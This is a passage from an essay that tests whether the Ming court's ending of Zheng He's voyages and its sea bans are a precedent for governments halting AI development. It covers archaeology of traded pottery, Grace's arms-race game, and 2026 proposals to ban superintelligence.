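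The evidence for Apollo is much stronger than the evidence for the Ming voyages. In a 1961 poll for the US government, 78% of people in Britain thought the Soviet Union was ahead in space, and 7% thought the United States was. Kennedy asked his advisers about several less ambitious goals and listed a crewed Moon landing last. He chose it after NASA told him it was the only sure way to beat the Soviets. Apollo cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars, more than four times as much as the project that built the first atomic bombs. No comparable record survives of the Yongle emperor weighing his options, and Musgrave and Nexon call their Ming evidence circumstantial. They also treat the timing of a project's end as only moderate support for their theory, and not as evidence against the economic and military alternatives.

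They may also go too far in dismissing practical benefits. The fleets suppressed pirates, fought local rulers and, in 1411, brought a captive king back from Sri Lanka. Siu's work, published five years later, argues that the voyages also earned substantial income from trade. But even on Siu's account, that income went to the emperor. He was also the main beneficiary of any prestige, while the officials who ended the voyages saw mostly the expense.

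The first premise is therefore true only in a weak sense. The Ming state had an unusual ability to send an army across an ocean, but the people who gave this up may not have thought they were making a sacrifice. A precedent for AI would need them to have thought so, because sceptics about AI restraint doubt that governments will forgo something they badly want. President Nixon ended the Apollo programme in 1972, after the United States had won the race to the Moon, and hardly anyone describes that as relinquishing a powerful technology.

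### Did the court give up a technology?

The end of the voyages counts as restraint in Maas's sense only if it was a decision to withhold a technology. The officials clearly made a decision in 1435, but it is harder to say which technology they withheld.

Blussé considers the logistics of the voyages impressive but sees no breakthrough in navigation. The fleets sailed with the monsoon winds along coastal routes that Southeast Asian, Indian, Arab and Persian sailors had opened. Chinese writers had described the Arab world and East Africa by 860, and Chinese merchants already traded at many of the ports where Zheng He stopped.

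The state also kept building seagoing ships. In 1439, while officials still dominated the court, the young Zhengtong emperor ordered one built for a mission from Bengal. In 1447 the court had another built for envoys from Java. The giant treasure ship is the best candidate for an abandoned technology, so the dispute over its size matters. If the largest ships were 120 metres long, about twice as long as any earlier ship, China gave up an extraordinary kind of shipbuilding, but if they were closer to 70 metres, it only stopped ordering large versions of a familiar kind of ship.

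The recorded objections were not about dangerous technology either. In 1421 officials complained that tributary activities "drained the Middle Kingdom". They believed that Heaven had sent the palace fire as a warning, and believed it more strongly when the fire went out four days after the emperor suspended the voyages. But they thought Heaven was angry about bad government, not about ships. The closest thing to a safety argument is in the later story about the destroyed records. In one version, an official named Liu Daxia complains that the voyages wasted money and grain and led to tens of thousands of deaths. He counted the deaths among the losses from a useless project, and did not suggest that the fleets might escape anyone's control or bring disaster on the world.

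This difference in motive affects how a government is likely to behave later. A government that cancels a project because of its cost can resume it when money is available, and has no particular reason to mind if others pursue it, whereas one that stops because of danger has reason to hold back even when it is rich, and to want others to hold back too. The Ming officials objected to paying for the emperor's fleets but not to seafaring as such, and in 1437 the court let people in one coastal region fish at sea again.

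There is still a good case for calling the end of the voyages restraint. Maas's definition doesn't require any particular motive, and the survey in his Verfassungsblog essay includes technologies abandoned for causes no nobler than the Ming officials'. French hovertrains, which rode on a cushion of air, were abandoned because of conflicts of interest within the state's elite, and nuclear-powered aircraft because of cost and concern about risk. If cases like these belong in the survey, it would be arbitrary to exclude the Ming fleets because the officials were protecting their budget. Maas later listed the fleets as a prestige project, but that doesn't weaken the case, since it describes why the voyages began. His definition also covers deployment, so it can include a state that keeps its shipbuilders but stops sending fleets across the ocean.

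The officials also disbanded the troops, took over the stores and limited the emperor's income, which made it much harder for a later ruler to restart the voyages. On this broad reading, they deliberately withheld long-range state fleets indefinitely. The case would still fail Grace's stricter test, because the officials were not acting out of concern for safety or ethics. It is better evidence for Maas's more practical suggestion that the interests of rival institutions can decide whether a state uses a technology. Two emperors had restarted the voyages despite years of complaints from the officials, who prevailed once they controlled the treasury.

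## Whether one state's halt can last, and what follows for AI

Some later emperors and eunuchs tried to revive the voyages, but officials resisted, and the dynasty fell in 1644 without sending another state fleet to the Indian Ocean. The fourth premise is true for state fleets, since the decision of 1435 lasted about two centuries. But people who cite the precedent often mean that China as a whole gave up the sea. That claim also depends on what private sailors did, and the court tried to control them through a separate policy.

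### The sea ban and the people who broke it

The *haijin* policy of 1371 began as a response to pirate raids on the coast and covered even fishing boats. By 1393 the penalty for going to sea without permission was banishment to an army post. Other rules banned building ocean-going junks and trading with foreigners inside China.

Tai, Daly and colleagues, in *The impact of Ming and Qing dynasty maritime bans on trade ceramics*, translate a harsher clause from a sixteenth-century law code. It prescribed public beheading for people who built unlicensed ships with two or more masts, took forbidden goods abroad to sell, and conspired with pirates. The clause is narrower than the popular claim that building a large ship was itself a capital crime.

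Ending the voyages at first loosened the ban. While the emperor had his own fleets, the ban protected his monopoly on overseas trade. In 1431 the Xuande emperor refused a request from Zhejiang province to let coastal people fish. The officials who stopped the voyages had no monopoly to protect, which helps explain why they allowed some fishing again in 1437. The court tightened the ban again from 1449, as piracy and rebellion spread along the coast, where one pirate leader besieged the port of Guangzhou for months.

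Many of the people who broke the ban were supposed to enforce it. Most of the smuggling cases historians have found in Ming records from 1368 to 1529 involved local officials or military officers. The court began to uncover gangs of smugglers in the 1430s, just as the voyages were ending, which suggests that private traders were taking over business the state had left. The records include only smugglers who were caught, so stricter policing could also explain why gangs began to appear in them. But Ch'oe Pu, a Korean traveller shipwrecked in China later in the century, described merchants who regularly went abroad and openly sold foreign goods in coastal cities.

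Over the next century the government alternately relaxed and tightened the rules. Coastal shipping became legal in Fujian province after 1452 and in Zhejiang after 1472. A great wave of piracy began in 1548, with several former merchants among its leaders, and in 1551 the government banned even fishing boats. In 1567 the governor of Fujian asked the court to lift the ban, and the court opened a port near Zhangzhou to Chinese merchants with permits, who could sail almost anywhere except Japan. The government issued 16 permits a year for the Philippine island of Luzon, but Spanish records show many more Chinese ships arriving in Manila.

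### Pottery from northern Sumatra

Archaeology gives a better idea of how much trade the ban stopped. Between 2015 and 2017, a team from Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, collected 52,939 pieces of broken pottery from the surface in villages along 40 km of coast. Tai and colleagues identified the origin and approximate date of 40,850 imported pieces by comparing them with finds from kilns, shipwrecks and museums. They then compared these dates with those of the bans recorded in Chinese documents.

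The team securely dated 2,400 pieces to before 1371, and nearly all of them were Chinese. It securely dated only 888 to the years from 1371 to 1529, or about six a year, compared with about 50 a year between 1529 and 1654. Cheap storage jars and bowls from Guangdong and Fujian had been the most common imports, but the team found just five pieces from each province for the whole ban period. Fine blue-and-white porcelain was an exception, with at least 254 pieces dating from between 1506 and 1521, under an emperor who relaxed the ban.

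Smugglers therefore did not come close to replacing the lost trade in pottery, at least in Aceh. A tsunami that destroyed the low-lying settlements on this coast at the end of the fourteenth century may also have contributed to the fall, although a trading site on higher ground went on importing Thai pottery. The Ming court restricted which kilns could make blue-and-white porcelain, so some of the shortage may have begun in the workshops. The pottery also doesn't show who owned the ships, since a Chinese captain could have carried Thai bowls.

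Foreign potters took over much of the market. Burmese and Thai wares partly replaced Chinese ones within several decades of the first ban. When the next dynasty, the Qing, closed the coast from the 1650s to 1684, Japanese and Vietnamese substitutes entered the market within years. Chinese potters won back most of the market after each closure, however, so a producer that stops does not always lose its lead permanently.

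### Did China pay for stopping?

Several well-known writers use the end of the voyages as a warning. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond argues that because China was politically unified, one decision could stop all its fleets. Europe had many rulers, so Columbus could keep asking until one agreed to pay for his voyage. The economic historian David Landes, in *The Wealth and Poverty of Nations* (1998), treats the withdrawal as a sign of the incuriosity that he thinks helped China fall behind. The economist Angus Deaton writes in *The Great Escape* (2013) that China's emperors banned ocean-going voyages in 1430 because they feared the power of merchants. But an emperor revived the voyages that year, and the officials who later ended them were trying to limit the emperor's power.

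Historians of maritime China reply that the country never stopped seafaring. Macmillan's *Zheng He's Voyages*, an extract from a history textbook, gives the newer view that China kept trading in the South China Sea and Indian Ocean, but the government left this trade to private merchants and migrants. The historian Timothy Brook argues that Chinese trade helped create an integrated regional economy, and that once foreign states were sending regular tribute missions, the court no longer needed expensive fleets to fetch them. Sailors still had written directions for routes as far as the mouth of the Persian Gulf. Between 1500 and 1800, about half the world's recorded silver output ended up in China, largely in payment for its goods.

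The state also kept a navy for coastal defence. In the 1590s, when Japan invaded Korea, a typical warship from Fujian carried a heavy cannon, a mortar and several smaller guns, and outclassed the Japanese ships.

This reply refutes the claim that the Chinese forgot how to sail, but stopping the fleets may still have harmed China. In 1511 the Portuguese conquered Melaka, a port that paid tribute to the Ming and that Zheng He had visited. Its ruler asked the Ming court for help and got none. When the Spanish authorities in Manila killed some 20,000 Chinese residents in 1603, the Ming did not retaliate. A state with an ocean-going fleet might have acted differently, though these events came long after 1433 and did not threaten the dynasty's survival. It is much harder to show that more voyages would have made China richer or started an industrial revolution.

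Diamond's point about unity holds up despite the criticism, but the same central authority could also restart the voyages, and did so twice. The world developing AI resembles his divided Europe more than Ming China, since a researcher or investor whom one government turns away can look for another.

### Maas's three conditions

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas names three features that seem to have helped states hold back from a technology on their own: it took a long time to build, with an uncertain reward and nothing profitable along the way; a single institution firmly controlled it; or the public disliked it. In 2022 he thought all three were absent or weaker for AI.

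The Ming voyages do not fit the condition about profit, because the fleets already existed and each voyage brought back goods the court could sell, even if the officials saw little of the money. AI fits even less well, since developers can sell each improvement. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) point out that AI is likely to be extremely useful to the economy and to militaries before progress would have to stop. This is a concession, since they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt.

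The Ming case shows most clearly how control by one institution makes a halt possible. The court owned the ships, paid the crews and appointed the commanders, so whoever controlled the court could end the programme with a few orders. No one has that power over AI, which competing companies are developing in more than one country. The nearest equivalent to the Ming dockyards is the supply of specialised chips. Training the most advanced systems requires many thousands of them, and Barnett and Scher hope governments can use this dependence to monitor and limit development.

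There is no sign that the Chinese public was averse to seafaring. The recorded complaints came from officials, and many people on the coast were willing to break the law to sail. For AI, public aversion is probably the condition that has changed the most since Maas wrote. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed his bill. OpenAI released a new model on the day he announced it, so any aversion had not yet stopped the companies.

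### When it pays to halt alone

Ming China had no rival at sea when it stopped. Grace describes a simple game that helps to show why this matters. In an ordinary arms race, as she models it, building weapons costs a player 1 unit, and a player who has more weapons than the other takes the other's 10 units. In her "safety-or-suicide" race, there is also a chance that building destroys everything both players have. Call that chance *p*. One player's expected payoffs are then:

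| | The other player halts | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

A player who builds alone uses up 1 unit, then either loses 10 more in a disaster, with probability *p*, or takes 10 from the rival, for an average gain of 9 − 20*p*. If both build, neither can take the other's units, so each uses up 1 and risks losing 10 more. A player who halts while the other builds loses 10, either to the disaster or to the rival.

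If both players have halted, neither gains by starting to build when *p* is above 0.45, because 9 − 20*p* is then below zero. If the other player is already building, halting is better only if *p* is above 0.9. Between these values, each player does best by copying the other. Grace's example sets *p* at 0.5, which is in this range. The thresholds are derived here from her payoffs, and she says the numbers are made up. A different cost or stake would move the thresholds, but in this game the danger needed to justify halting alone is always twice the danger needed to keep a mutual halt stable.

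Some leaders of AI companies describe their position in much the same way. Early in 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he favoured trying to slow down on similar terms.

Ming officials could weigh the voyages' costs against their returns without worrying that another power would use its own fleet to take everything China had. Their decision to end the voyages is therefore no evidence that a state would stop while a dangerous rival carried on.

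The game may make halting alone look worse than it is, because in it, a second builder adds no danger. If each player's project carried its own independent chance *p* of disaster, halting alone would be the better choice when *p* is above about 0.68, instead of 0.9. Grace also tried a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival is racing as fast as it can, yet a player still does best by putting everything into safety, because half the benefit of that work reaches the rival. A government that stopped racing but shared its safety research might therefore do better than one that simply stopped.

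### Proposals for national and international limits

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September 2026. It would ban developing or deploying any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, according to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison. He says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

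A national ban of this kind would resemble the *haijin* more than the end of the voyages, because the government would be restricting private companies instead of cancelling its own project. The Ming record on such bans is discouraging, but AI developers would find it harder to hide than smugglers in small ships did, because training a leading AI system takes a large data centre. Sanders has also proposed, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a federal moratorium on AI data centres, which are easier to inspect than research. Neither law would stop a company from building abroad, beyond American control.

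The superintelligence bill addresses part of this problem by directing the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Barnett and Scher recommend a similar approach as one option, in which the United States halts first and then negotiates. They think a halt in the United States alone is unlikely to last long, because other countries would eventually catch up. But if American companies had a large enough lead, a domestic halt could allow time for negotiation, and the sacrifice would show other governments that the United States took the danger seriously. If the lead were small or absent, China would have to stop at the same time.

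Other governments would also have to believe that the halt would outlast the leaders who ordered it. Patell and Guest (2026) examine a related problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, though they use "restraint" differently from Maas. They ask how the United States could build powerful AI and still convince its rivals that it would not use it to threaten their survival. A country's intentions can change with its leaders, as China's did in 1424 and 1430, and a promise made now may mean little once AI has made the country far more powerful. They therefore consider steps that would penalize breaking the promise or make it impossible to break, such as keeping American AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize them. The Ming officials' limits on the emperor's ships and income worked in a similar way. Patell and Guest think such commitments would be very hard to make credible if American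 dominance were certain, but more feasible while rivals remain unsure what AI will be able to do.

Britain has put international agreement first. In "We need to draw a line in the sand", which the UK Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. These measures would not require anyone to stop building AI, but the disclosures and checks could make a later halt easier because each government would know more about what the others were doing.
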